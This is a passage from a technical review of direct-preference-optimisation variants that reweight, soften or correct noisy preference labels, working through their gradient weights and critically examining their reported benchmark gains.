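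The equation's right-hand side also has a problem. In Xu and colleagues' loss, the label depends only on whether the noisy difference is positive, so the right-hand side should be the probability that it is positive, not the average of σ(noisy difference). If the noise follows a logistic distribution, that probability is exactly σ(true difference), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and there is no shrinkage.

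The last step also gives no reason to reduce the weight of pairs with no reward gap. Noise of +1 or −1 shifts the average probability by 0.9 percentage points at a true difference of 4, by 4.1 points at a difference of 1, and not at all at a difference of zero. By this measure, noise distorts these pairs the least. The argument also concerns the true difference, whereas MWPO's weight uses the policy's margin, which is only loosely correlated with outside scores.

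The shrinkage caused by random label errors is a better argument for the strength weight, since inflated margins partly offset it.

### FocalPO: differentiating through the weight

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, also multiply the DPO loss by a power of σ(m), but for a different reason. They cite a finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranked wrongly before training, even though those pairs dominate its gradient. On this view, training on these pairs is largely wasted, though their labels may be right.

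They adapted focal loss, a method from computer vision that makes a model concentrate on difficult examples, and reversed its direction. Their first version multiplied the loss by (1 − σ(m))^(−γ), which often produced invalid gradients in training. They replaced it with

loss = −σ(m)^γ × log σ(m)

This looks like MWPO's strength weighting with γ in place of α. The difference is that FocalPO also differentiates the factor σ(m)^γ, which adds a second term:

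gradient weight = σ(m)^γ × σ(−m) × (1 + γ × log σ(m))

Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05 in their experiments.

| Margin m | Plain DPO | Factor held constant, γ = 0.05 | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For small γ, the bracket 1 + γ × log σ(m) is close to σ(m)^γ, so differentiating through the factor roughly doubles the exponent. FocalPO at γ = 0.05 therefore behaves much like MWPO's strength weight at α = 0.1. This is a far milder change than the α values of 0.4 to 0.8 that Xu and colleagues tried.

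With γ = 0.05, the FocalPO formula gives the highest gradient weight at a margin of about m = −2.2, where a pair gets one and a half times the weight of a pair at zero. This differs from Liu and colleagues' description of a bell-shaped curve with the highest weights at margins close to zero. FocalPO still emphasises pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, though less than DPO does.

Their Mistral model also used β = 0.01. At that value, the margin reaches −2 only if training lowers the log-probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one by 200. Most pairs are unlikely to move that far in one pass through the data, so the weights should stay close to plain DPO's, and a large gain from such a small change would be surprising.

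A larger γ would cause a different problem, because the bracket becomes negative once log σ(m) falls below −1/γ, and the update then favours the rejected response. At γ = 0.05, this happens only at margins below about −20, but at γ = 1 it would happen below −0.54.

### Dr. DPO: the same weight, normalised over the batch

A method from 2024 had already used the strength weight in almost the same form. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which replaces the average DPO loss with

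loss = −β′ × log(average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′))

Here β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. Differentiating the loss multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by

weight = σ(m)^(1/β′) / (average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over the batch)

The numerator is MWPO's strength weight with α = 1/β′, so the default β′ = 1 corresponds to α = 1. The denominator is the same for every pair in the batch, so it scales the whole update without changing the pairs' relative influence. Xu and colleagues did not include Dr. DPO among their baselines, so their results don't show whether MWPO's strength weight improves on it.

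Normalising over the batch can cause a problem in practice if the training code computes the average separately on each processor, because the weights then depend on how many pairs each processor handles at a time. With a single pair per processor, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the weight is always 1 and the method reduces to plain DPO.

Wu and colleagues derive the loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model for the least favourable data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Their objective instead uses the distribution under which the policy already fits the labels best, so pairs that contradict the policy lose weight.

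The paper's example uses two pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, with log σ(m) values of −0.1 and −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect. But at the default β′ of 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58, and multiplying by σ(−m) gives gradient weights of 0.14 and 0.37. The flipped pair still has 2.7 times as much influence as the correct one, compared with 6.6 times in plain DPO.

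Wu and colleagues tested the default on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after randomly swapping up to 40% of the training labels. Dr. DPO predicted held-out labels more accurately than DPO at every noise level, by 2.6 points with no added flips and 3.6 points with 40%. They attribute the gain without added flips to errors already in the dataset. Resistance to flipped labels may not fully explain the advantage, since most of it was present before they added any noise. Nor does it obviously explain why Dr. DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4, was higher after training with 40% of the labels flipped (61.7%) than with the original labels (56.7%).

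### PACMR-DPO: learning the weighting function

MWPO and Dr. DPO both fix the shape of the weighting function in advance. PACMR-DPO (prompt-augmentation-consistency meta-reweighted DPO), which Qu and colleagues published in July 2026, learns it during training. Each pair's weight is

weight = σ(a × m + b)

A small neural network computes a and b for each pair from the margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. Its outputs start near a = 1 and b = 0, the values at which the weight equals MWPO's strength weight with α = 1. A larger a makes the weight fall more steeply for pairs that contradict the policy, and b moves the point at which it falls.

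The network needs some signal of whether its weights are good. Qu and colleagues use the idea that a reliable policy should rank two responses the same way when the prompt is reworded. Every ten updates, the method adjusts the network as follows:

1. Weight a batch of training pairs and make a trial update to the policy.
2. Take other pairs, ignore their labels, and record which response the updated policy prefers. Keep only pairs where it gives one response a probability of at least 60%.
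3. Translate the prompts into Chinese and back, and measure how well the policy reproduces its preferences on the reworded prompts.
4. Adjust the network so that its weights would have improved this agreement, then make the real update with the new weights.

A policy can be consistent and still be wrong, since it can repeat a bias on both versions of a prompt. Qu and colleagues checked this with policies trained on the original labels. Among pairs that passed the 60% threshold, the policy's preference matched the original label in 83% of TL;DR pairs (summaries of Reddit posts) and 76% of HH-RLHF pairs (dialogues). A policy trained on flipped labels would probably do worse.

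#### Results with random flips

The main experiments trained Llama-2-7B on preference pairs after randomly swapping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with plain DPO's, judging each pair of answers in both orders. The score is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a method that wins as often as it loses against plain DPO scores 1.

| Task and share of labels flipped | Fixed weight σ(m) | Dr. DPO | PACMR-DPO |
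|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.61 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The fixed weight is MWPO's strength weight at α = 1 without the length weight, assuming its gradient was blocked as in PACMR-DPO. Dr. DPO at its default setting should therefore behave almost identically. As expected, the scores are nearly the same on TL;DR and within 0.06 on HH-RLHF.

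All three methods clearly beat plain DPO, so reducing the weight of pairs that contradict the policy helps against random flips. The benefit of learning the function is less consistent. Each score comes from a single training run and, with 800 comparisons, has a standard error of about 0.026. PACMR-DPO's lead over the fixed weight is well outside this error in only two of the six settings (TL;DR with 40% flipped and HH-RLHF with 30% flipped).

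The choice of threshold also affects the result. On TL;DR with 20% of pairs flipped, PACMR-DPO scored 1.48 at the 60% threshold, 1.45 at 55% and 1.34 at 70%. The fixed weight, which needs no threshold, scored 1.44. Qu and colleagues chose 60% as a compromise after seeing such comparisons, so their results may slightly overstate how well their method performs.

IPO, which trains toward a finite margin, scored between 0.59 and 0.89, below plain DPO in every setting. But Qu and colleagues ran it with DPO's hyperparameters instead of tuning it, so the result is weak evidence against IPO.

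The learned weights are less useful when many labels are flipped. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, correctly labelled pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. As flipped labels become more common, the policy learns from more of them, and its margins become a less reliable guide to which labels are wrong.

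Random flips are also an easier test than weak pairs. They affect clear pairs as often as weak ones, and a clear pair with a flipped label tends to end up with a strongly negative margin, where these weights are small. A weak pair with a flipped label usually has a margin near zero, where the same weights give it almost as much influence as a correctly labelled pair.

Qu and colleagues also tested a simpler training signal for the network, which requires checking a few hundred labels. They kept the same weighting function but trained it to reduce the DPO loss on a clean set of 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH-RLHF. Three language models checked the labels, and the researchers reversed a label only when all three judged it wrong. On TL;DR, this version scored 1.53 against 1.50 for the consistency signal with 40% of labels flipped, but 1.41 against 1.48 with 20% flipped. On HH-RLHF, it scored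 slightly lower than the consistency signal at every noise level.

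## Softening or correcting labels instead of weighting them

Weighting by the margin leaves weak pairs with most of their influence, because their margins tend to stay near zero. Other methods keep every pair but change the target its label sets. A softened label might set a target of 80% for the chosen response instead of 100%, while a corrected label swaps the two responses.

### One flip rate for every pair

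The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, uses label smoothing. It mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

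rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If random errors swap each label with probability ε, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the original labels, so the correction is unbiased.

The two formulas look alike but have opposite effects on the gradient weight:

cDPO gradient weight = σ(−m) − ε

rDPO gradient weight = σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

The earlier example pair had a margin of 0.8. With ε = 0.2, the methods treat it as follows:

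| | Loss | Gradient weight | Gradient weight if the label were flipped (m = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| cDPO | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| rDPO | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.02 |

Under cDPO, the weight reaches zero at a margin of m = 1.39, where the policy gives the label a probability of 80%. At larger margins, the weight is negative and pushes the margin back down. Under rDPO, the weight never falls below 0.33, so each pair keeps pushing its margin up. This is harmless only if swapped labels on similar pairs cancel the push. If the policy memorises individual labels, the pushes don't cancel and its margins can grow without limit.

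With many labels per pair, rDPO corrects for swapped labels as intended. In the earlier example, a processing error swapped 20% of the labels and cut the share favouring response A from 95% to 77%. rDPO recovers the 95%. cDPO's label smoothing restrains overconfidence but moves the policy further from the raters' true preference, to 66%.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, compared all three losses on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 safety-related pairs. These are win rates judged by GPT-4.1 mini, with no added flips:

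| Base model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 59.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 82.7% |

The differences in results may have little to do with label noise. rDPO makes stronger updates than plain DPO on every pair and keeps making them on pairs the policy has already learned, while cDPO makes weaker ones. Training plain DPO for longer would show how much of rDPO's gain comes from its stronger updates.

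Papers also use the name rDPO inconsistently. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives cDPO's formula under that name. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) cites a paper about length penalties for its rDPO baseline. A method reported to beat "rDPO" may therefore not have been compared with the unbiased correction.

### Why one rate does not fit weak pairs

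Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a reward gap of 0.1 and the other half a gap of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 48% of the labels in the first half are flipped and 5% in the second, an average of 26%. With ε = 0.26, cDPO gives every pair a target margin of about 1.0, which is ten times the true gap for the weak pairs and a third of it for the clear ones.

rDPO fails differently. About 95% of raters agree on a clear pair, which is more than the 74% that a flip rate of 26% would allow. No finite margin can explain this, so rDPO keeps widening the margin however many labels the pair has.

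rDPO's ε accounts only for labels that were swapped after the rater chose, called reversed labels here. These can appear on any pair. Raters' own errors concentrate on weak pairs, where the choice itself is unreliable, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for these errors.

Neither correction can tell the two groups apart at the first update, when every margin is zero.

### A soft label from the quality difference

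Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), a method from 2024, sets a separate target for each pair. It converts a measured quality difference, such as the difference between two ratings, into a probability using the Bradley–Terry formula:

t = σ(k × quality difference)

loss = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

The constant k converts rating points into units of reward. The gradient weight is t − σ(m), where t is the target and σ(m) is the policy's preference, so the pair stops changing the policy when the two match. If k is right, this weight equals the average weight the pair would get if it were labelled many times.

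Softening the label this way reduces the influence of weak pairs much more than MWPO's weight does. At the first update, a pair with a gap of 0.1 has a gradient weight of 0.025 and a pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for both under plain DPO. If the score contradicts the label, the target falls below 50%, which corrects the label without a separate rule.

Softening labels this way requires a score for every pair, and if k is too large, the targets are overconfident. The scores are most likely to put the two responses in the wrong order when the pair is close, but the targets for close pairs stay near 50%, so these errors have little effect.

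### γ-PO: lower targets for small margins

Without quality scores, a method can fall back on the policy's own margin. Sun and colleagues' γ-PO subtracts a target γ from each pair's margin before computing the loss:

loss = −log σ(m − γ)

The gradient weight becomes σ(γ − m), so a lower target means a weaker push. Before each update, γ-PO chooses the targets that minimise

average of −log σ(m − γ) + τ × (divergence of the targets from equal values)

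The average target stays fixed. Lowering a target reduces the first term most when the pair's margin is small or negative, so those pairs get lower targets and pairs with large margins get higher ones. The setting τ limits how far the targets spread. The method also uses a queue of recent margins, because a single batch is too small to represent the whole distribution.

Sun and colleagues assume that a pair with a small margin is ambiguous and that the policy should learn less from it. They tested this with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model, divides log-probabilities by length and already has a fixed target margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates and lists the method they call rDPO as label smoothing.

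| Base model (instruction-tuned) | DPO | DPO + smoothing | DPO + γ-PO | SimPO | SimPO + smoothing | SimPO + γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 54.3% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 34.1% | 34.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 39.0% |

γ-PO improves on both methods for every model. But uniform smoothing does almost as well in half of these comparisons, which leaves little for the separate targets to explain. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is an average relative improvement over the best baseline, not a difference in percentage points.

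The targets also vary little in some runs. For Mistral, Sun and colleagues plot targets from about 0.23 to 0.28. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so this range can change a pair's gradient weight by at most 0.0125. That seems unlikely to account for the whole 1.9-point gain over SimPO, and tuning or variation between runs may have contributed.

The γ-PO paper describes its method as label smoothing with a rate that adapts to each pair and is higher for ambiguous ones. Its proof does not quite support this. The proof sets the γ-PO loss equal to the label-smoothed loss, which gives a negative smoothing rate for a pair with a small positive margin and a lowered target. Setting the gradients equal gives a positive rate, so the description holds for the updates but not for the losses.

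### MADPO: a stronger push on small gaps

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, draws the opposite conclusion from a small difference. On this view, a pair with a small gap contains a subtle preference that the policy will miss unless training amplifies it. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. It then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

weight = σ(c × h) / σ(h)

where h is the reward model's gap, chosen minus rejected. The factor c is above 1 when the gap is smaller than a chosen threshold and below 1 when it is larger. If the reward model contradicts the label by more than the threshold, the weight is simply 1, which prevents it from growing without limit.

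With many labels and an accurate reward model, the policy learns a margin of c times the true gap for a pair below the threshold. At c = 2, a gap of 0.5 becomes a margin of 1, so the policy learns a 73% preference from a 62% majority.

With one label per pair, the weight does something else:

| Reward model's gap h | Weight at c = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.15 |

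At c = 2, the formula raises a pair's weight by at most about 21%, and only when the reward model's ranking matches the label. It cuts the weight by far more when the ranking contradicts the label. MADPO may therefore help mainly by discounting contradicted labels, rather than by amplifying subtle preferences.

Rho tested MADPO on a small scale, training Gemma-3-270M to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied true rewards between −3 and 3, and simulated raters chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. When both responses came from the same model, MADPO reached an average reward of 2.23, compared with 1.62 for DPO. When each pair contrasted a generated review with a real negative one, MADPO averaged 1.95 and DPO 1.48.

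MADPO had an advantage in tuning, since Rho reports its best result from six settings for each dataset but ran DPO with a single setting. Two of the thresholds Rho tried were 7 and 10, although no true gap could exceed 6. With an accurate reward model, every pair would fall below those thresholds, so MADPO would have no clear pairs to dampen.

γ-PO and MADPO do not contradict each other as directly as they seem to. γ-PO looks at the policy's margin, while MADPO looks at a reward model's gap. A pair with a small margin and a large gap is worth learning from, yet γ-PO would weaken its push. A pair with a small gap has an unreliable label, yet MADPO would strengthen its push whenever the reward model happened to agree. Each method therefore errs on a different kind of pair.

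### wDPO: partly reversing contradicted labels

wDPO uses the policy's margin to decide which labels to correct. It leaves every label alone for the first 30% of training, because early margins are unreliable. After that, it gives each pair in a batch a correction w between 0 and 1 and mixes the two losses:

loss = −(1 − w) log σ(m) − w log σ(−m)

This method is cDPO with a separate ε, written w, for each pair, so the gradient weight is σ(−m) − w. Swapping a pair's label lowers its loss by −log σ(m) + log σ(−m), which simplifies to −m. Only pairs with a negative margin m therefore gain from a swap, and the sparsemax formula concentrates a fixed correction budget on the largest gains.

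Suppose three pairs in a batch of ten have margins of −4, −3.5 and −1, and the rest have positive margins. With an average budget of 0.1 per pair, the corrections are 0.75 for the first pair, 0.25 for the second and zero for the others.

| Margin m | Correction w | Gradient weight in DPO | Gradient weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| −3.5 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
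| −1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In this example, the method weakens the most contradicted label but does not reverse its effect, which would require w above 0.98. The default budget is three times as large, so full reversals are possible, but pairs with near-zero margins still receive little or no correction when the batch contains strong contradictions.

In a second step, to limit extreme losses, wDPO pulls any loss above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way towards that percentile. If training treats the percentile as a constant, this reduces the pair's gradient, so the step is a form of reweighting.

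Liu and colleagues intend the cap to handle ambiguous pairs. It can do so only after the policy has learned most of the other pairs, because a pair with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, which is in the top 30% of losses only when most are lower.

They randomly flipped some of the training labels and measured win rates for Pythia-2.8B:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | wDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
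| 0% | 44.2% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 56.6% | 58.2% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 55.1% |

wDPO came first at every flip rate, but Dr. DPO, which only reweights pairs, was within 1.6 to 2.5 points of it. The lead over plain DPO was slightly larger without added flips (15.7 points) than with 30% flipped (13.3 points). Resistance to the added flips therefore cannot explain most of it. Errors already in the dataset might, and so might a general change in how fast the policy learns.

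When Liu and colleagues used the two steps separately, the cap on losses helped more than the label correction. Combining them worked best. The wDPO results therefore support limiting the influence of contradicted pairs more strongly than they support correcting their labels.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO (posterior label correction DPO) adds a third possibility, that neither response deserves a preference. After a warm-up with plain DPO, it processes each pair in four steps:

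1. Standardise the margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, which gives z.
2. Score three states. The clean score rises with z, the flipped score falls with z, and the tied score is highest at z = 0.
3. Convert the scores into three weights that add up to 1, and use them to mix three losses: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the responses swapped, and log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero.
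4. Blend this mixture with the plain DPO loss, giving it more influence the more one state dominates.

Standardising corrects for the growth of margins during training, but subtracting the mean moves the zero point to the average margin. If the average margin is 1, a pair with m = 0.2 has a negative z, which counts as evidence that its label is flipped even though the policy slightly favours the chosen response. The tied score is also highest for pairs with an average margin, rather than for pairs whose two responses the policy favours equally.

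The last step also matters for weak pairs, because the method falls back on plain DPO and treats the label as certain when the three weights are nearly equal. This protects against unfounded corrections, but it also treats the most uncertain labels as fully reliable.

Cho and colleagues tested the tied state by replacing 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. A model trained on the original data gave the tied state an average weight of 0.094 on these pairs and 0.084 on the others. The flipped weight rose more, from 0.127 to 0.194. The clean weight on the tied pairs was still 0.711, so the method mostly treated them as clean.

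Training on such data nevertheless favoured PLC-DPO, whose average win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% added ties. The flipped state probably accounted for much of this gain, since mixing the ordinary and swapped losses already softens the label. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

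Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, as judged by a reward model. The average varied widely by dataset. It was 74.3% on HH-Golden and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but only 50.6% on Nectar and 50.2% on ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean.

### RW-DPO: estimating each label's reliability

RW-DPO, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (published in October 2026), estimates a reliability w for each label. A value of 1 means that the label is trusted, 0 means that it is reversed, and ½ means that it carries no information, as in a tie. The method works as follows:

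1. Train the policy with plain DPO.
2. Divide every margin by a robust estimate of the margins' spread, without subtracting the mean. A negative result z still means that the policy disagrees with the label.
3. Set w = 1 for every pair with z above a cut-off −c, and lower it for the rest.
4. Continue training with the loss −log[w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)], then repeat from step 2.

A penalty on low reliability keeps most labels at exactly 1. The penalty stops growing at a certain point, so a strongly contradicted label can also reach exactly 0. On the first pass, the paper's update for pairs beyond the cut-off simplifies to

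w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|))

With c = 0.85, the value used in the paper's language-model experiments, w is 0.91 at z = −1, 0.66 at z = −2 and 0.58 at z = −4. Later passes lower these values slightly, but they stay above ½ at this setting, so the method reduces the influence of suspect labels without reversing any.

RW-DPO mixes the probabilities of the two labels before taking the logarithm, whereas cDPO and wDPO mix the losses. This makes RW-DPO's gradient much smaller when the policy disagrees with a label whose reliability is only slightly above ½. For a pair with m = −2 and w = 0.57, RW-DPO's gradient weight is 0.03, compared with 0.45 when the losses are mixed in the same proportions and 0.88 for plain DPO. When the mixture is inside the logarithm, a reversed label can explain the disagreement, so the pair has little effect on the policy.

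Weak pairs benefit least. The model represents a tie by w = ½, but a tied pair usually has a margin near zero. This is above the cut-off, so the model still treats the pair's label as fully reliable.

The paper also reports simulations in which the researchers knew which labels they had reversed. When they reversed labels only on pairs with gaps of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the others, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the reversed labels and 15% of the others. When the reversals were random, RW-DPO's average estimation error was 0.381, compared with 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for rDPO. A classical method that puts one flip rate for all pairs inside the logarithm had an error of 0.385, so separate reliabilities added little to accuracy in that case.

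### How much one label can reveal

No method can find every reversed label, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. RW-DPO's paper considers a pair whose true gap d is known and whose single label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best possible guess about the label is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The best guess is that a label was reversed whenever it marks the worse response as preferred. This guess is wrong whenever the rater chose the worse response, whether or not the label was then reversed. Its error rate is therefore the chance that a rater prefers the worse response, which is 48% at a gap of 0.1 and 5% at a gap of 3.

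If we know the size of the gap but not which response is better, the same formula gives the probability that any single label is flipped. Flipped labels are therefore most common on weak pairs, where they are also hardest to find.

In practice, reversals are less common than intact labels, which makes them even harder to detect in weak pairs. If 10% of labels are reversed, a contradictory label is more likely to be a reversal than an honest choice only when e^|d| exceeds 9, which means a gap above about 2.2. Below that gap, the most accurate rule flags nothing, so it finds no reversals. If 20% are reversed, the threshold is a gap of about 1.4. More labels for the same pair would help, since no formula applied to the existing label can be more accurate than this rule.

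The paper proves that RW-DPO can recover the direction of the preferences and most of the reversed labels as the dataset grows, even when a fixed share of labels is reversed. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The margin is a linear function of a fixed number of features.
- Every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, with no ties or partial reliability.
- The initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction.
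- The cut-off c shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.
- Reward gaps grow faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs.

The third assumption can fail if reversals follow a pattern. If raters consistently favour an irrelevant feature, plain DPO can learn to favour it too, and RW-DPO then starts from the wrong policy and stays near it. The theorems don't cover the language-model experiments, because those use a fixed cut-off and never reverse a label.

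For weak pairs, the last assumption is the most restrictive. Together with a condition that few pairs lie near a tie, it implies that the share of pairs with a gap below log n shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs, n, grows. For a dataset of 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11, and at that gap a rater would pick the worse response about once in 60,000 comparisons. The guarantee thus applies to datasets with almost no weak pairs.

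## Testing whether the weighting helped

RW-DPO's guarantee doesn't cover weak pairs and MWPO has no guarantee, so the case for weighting depends on experiments. Xu and colleagues tested MWPO on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. MWPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all four, and its answers were shorter than DPO's.

| Model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | WPO | MWPO | MWPO's answer length compared with DPO's |
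|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8.4% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 23.8% | −9.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.8% | 43.1% | 47.4% | 46.3% | 33.0% | 49.5% | −9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 11.6% | 10.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 14.9% | −7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.9% | −11.5% |

R-DPO subtracts a penalty for length from the implicit reward. WPO weights each pair by how probable its responses are under the current policy, which makes training on a fixed dataset more like training on the policy's own output.

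### How much of MWPO's lead is established

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If each prompt gave a simple win or loss, a win rate near 24% would have a standard error of

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 805) = 1.5 percentage points

The judge's fractional scores and the length correction change this figure somewhat. The difference in score between two such policies has a standard error of about 2 points, or less if they tend to win on the same prompts. MWPO's 0.3-point lead over WPO on Mistral-7B is therefore not established, and its 3.0-point lead over SimPO is uncertain. Its 8.7-point lead over DPO is too large to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen.

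That lead depends heavily on the DPO run. For Mistral-7B, Xu and colleagues trained MWPO themselves but took the other policies from another group's published weights. In their FocalPO experiments, Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and used the same judge. Their DPO policy scored 20.6%, compared with 15.1% for the one Xu and colleagues used. Against that run, MWPO's lead would shrink to 3.2 points.

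For the other three models, Xu and colleagues searched over settings for each method. They published the ranges for DPO's β and MWPO's α, but none for the learning rate or for WPO. Two baseline runs appear to have failed. WPO scored 10 points below DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and SimPO scored barely higher than the starting model on Llama-3.2-3B.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On Mistral-7B, MWPO averaged 46.2% over five tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 44.9% for DPO. The difference came from gains of about 4 points each on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 42.6% for the starting model to 33.1% with DPO and 30.0% with MWPO. All nine preference-trained policies scored lower on GSM8K than the starting model, and MWPO scored lowest.

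### The strength weight on its own

MWPO combines a strength weight with a length weight, so its overall results cannot show whether weighting by preference strength helps. Xu and colleagues tested the two weights separately on Mistral-7B. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model rather than training all the model's parameters.

With the strength weight alone, the length-controlled win rate was higher than DPO's at every α tested, from 0.2 to 0.8. But the answers were also longer than DPO's at every α, and they grew longer as α rose. This is probably because length and margin are linked in this dataset.

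With the length weight alone, answers were more than 20% shorter than DPO's, and the win rate was still higher than DPO's at moderate settings. Some of MWPO's advantage over DPO may therefore not come from weighting pairs by preference strength.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they also varied how the weights combine and how strongly the length weight reacts to a difference in length.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
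|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 11.17% | 1,871 |
| MWPO (geometric mixing, length scale 0.01) | 12.87% | 1,656 |
| Arithmetic mixing | 10.24% | 1,705 |
| Harmonic mixing | 10.17% | 1,504 |
| Length scale 0.005 | 11.21% | 1,839 |
| Length scale 0.025 | 9.75% | 1,326 |
| Length scale 0.05 | 1.72% | 227 |

Only the chosen settings score noticeably higher than DPO, and even their 1.7-point lead is about one standard error. Either MWPO is sensitive to these settings or the scores are too noisy to rank them.

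The collapse at a length scale of 0.05 is real, and the formula explains it. Take two pairs with the same margin, one whose chosen response is L tokens longer than the rejected one and another whose chosen response is L tokens shorter. The second pair's weight is larger by a factor of

e^((1−α) × length scale × L)

With α = 0.6 and L = 200, this factor is 2.2 at a scale of 0.01 and 55 at a scale of 0.05. At 0.05, the policy learns almost entirely from pairs that favour the shorter response. MWPO would need a smaller scale on a dataset with larger length differences.

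### FocalPO's results

Liu and colleagues compared FocalPO with DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. For Llama, they tried four learning rates per method and reported the best result.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: length-controlled win rate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: length-controlled win rate | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
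| DPO | 48.2% | 33.1% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 33.8% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| FocalPO | 54.7% | 34.6% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

FocalPO's 6.5-point gain over DPO on Llama is about two and a half standard errors. Its other gains over DPO, and all of its gains over SimPO, could be due to chance. A small gain on Mistral is expected, because β was so low there that FocalPO's gradient weights should have stayed close to DPO's.

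The same researchers also tested the opposite idea, giving more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. This did worse than DPO, which they take as support for emphasising correctly ranked pairs. But this version also changes DPO's weights much more strongly than FocalPO does, because it uses an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05. At a margin of 2, it cuts a pair's gradient weight from DPO's 0.119 to 0.028, while FocalPO cuts it only to 0.118.

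### Random flips

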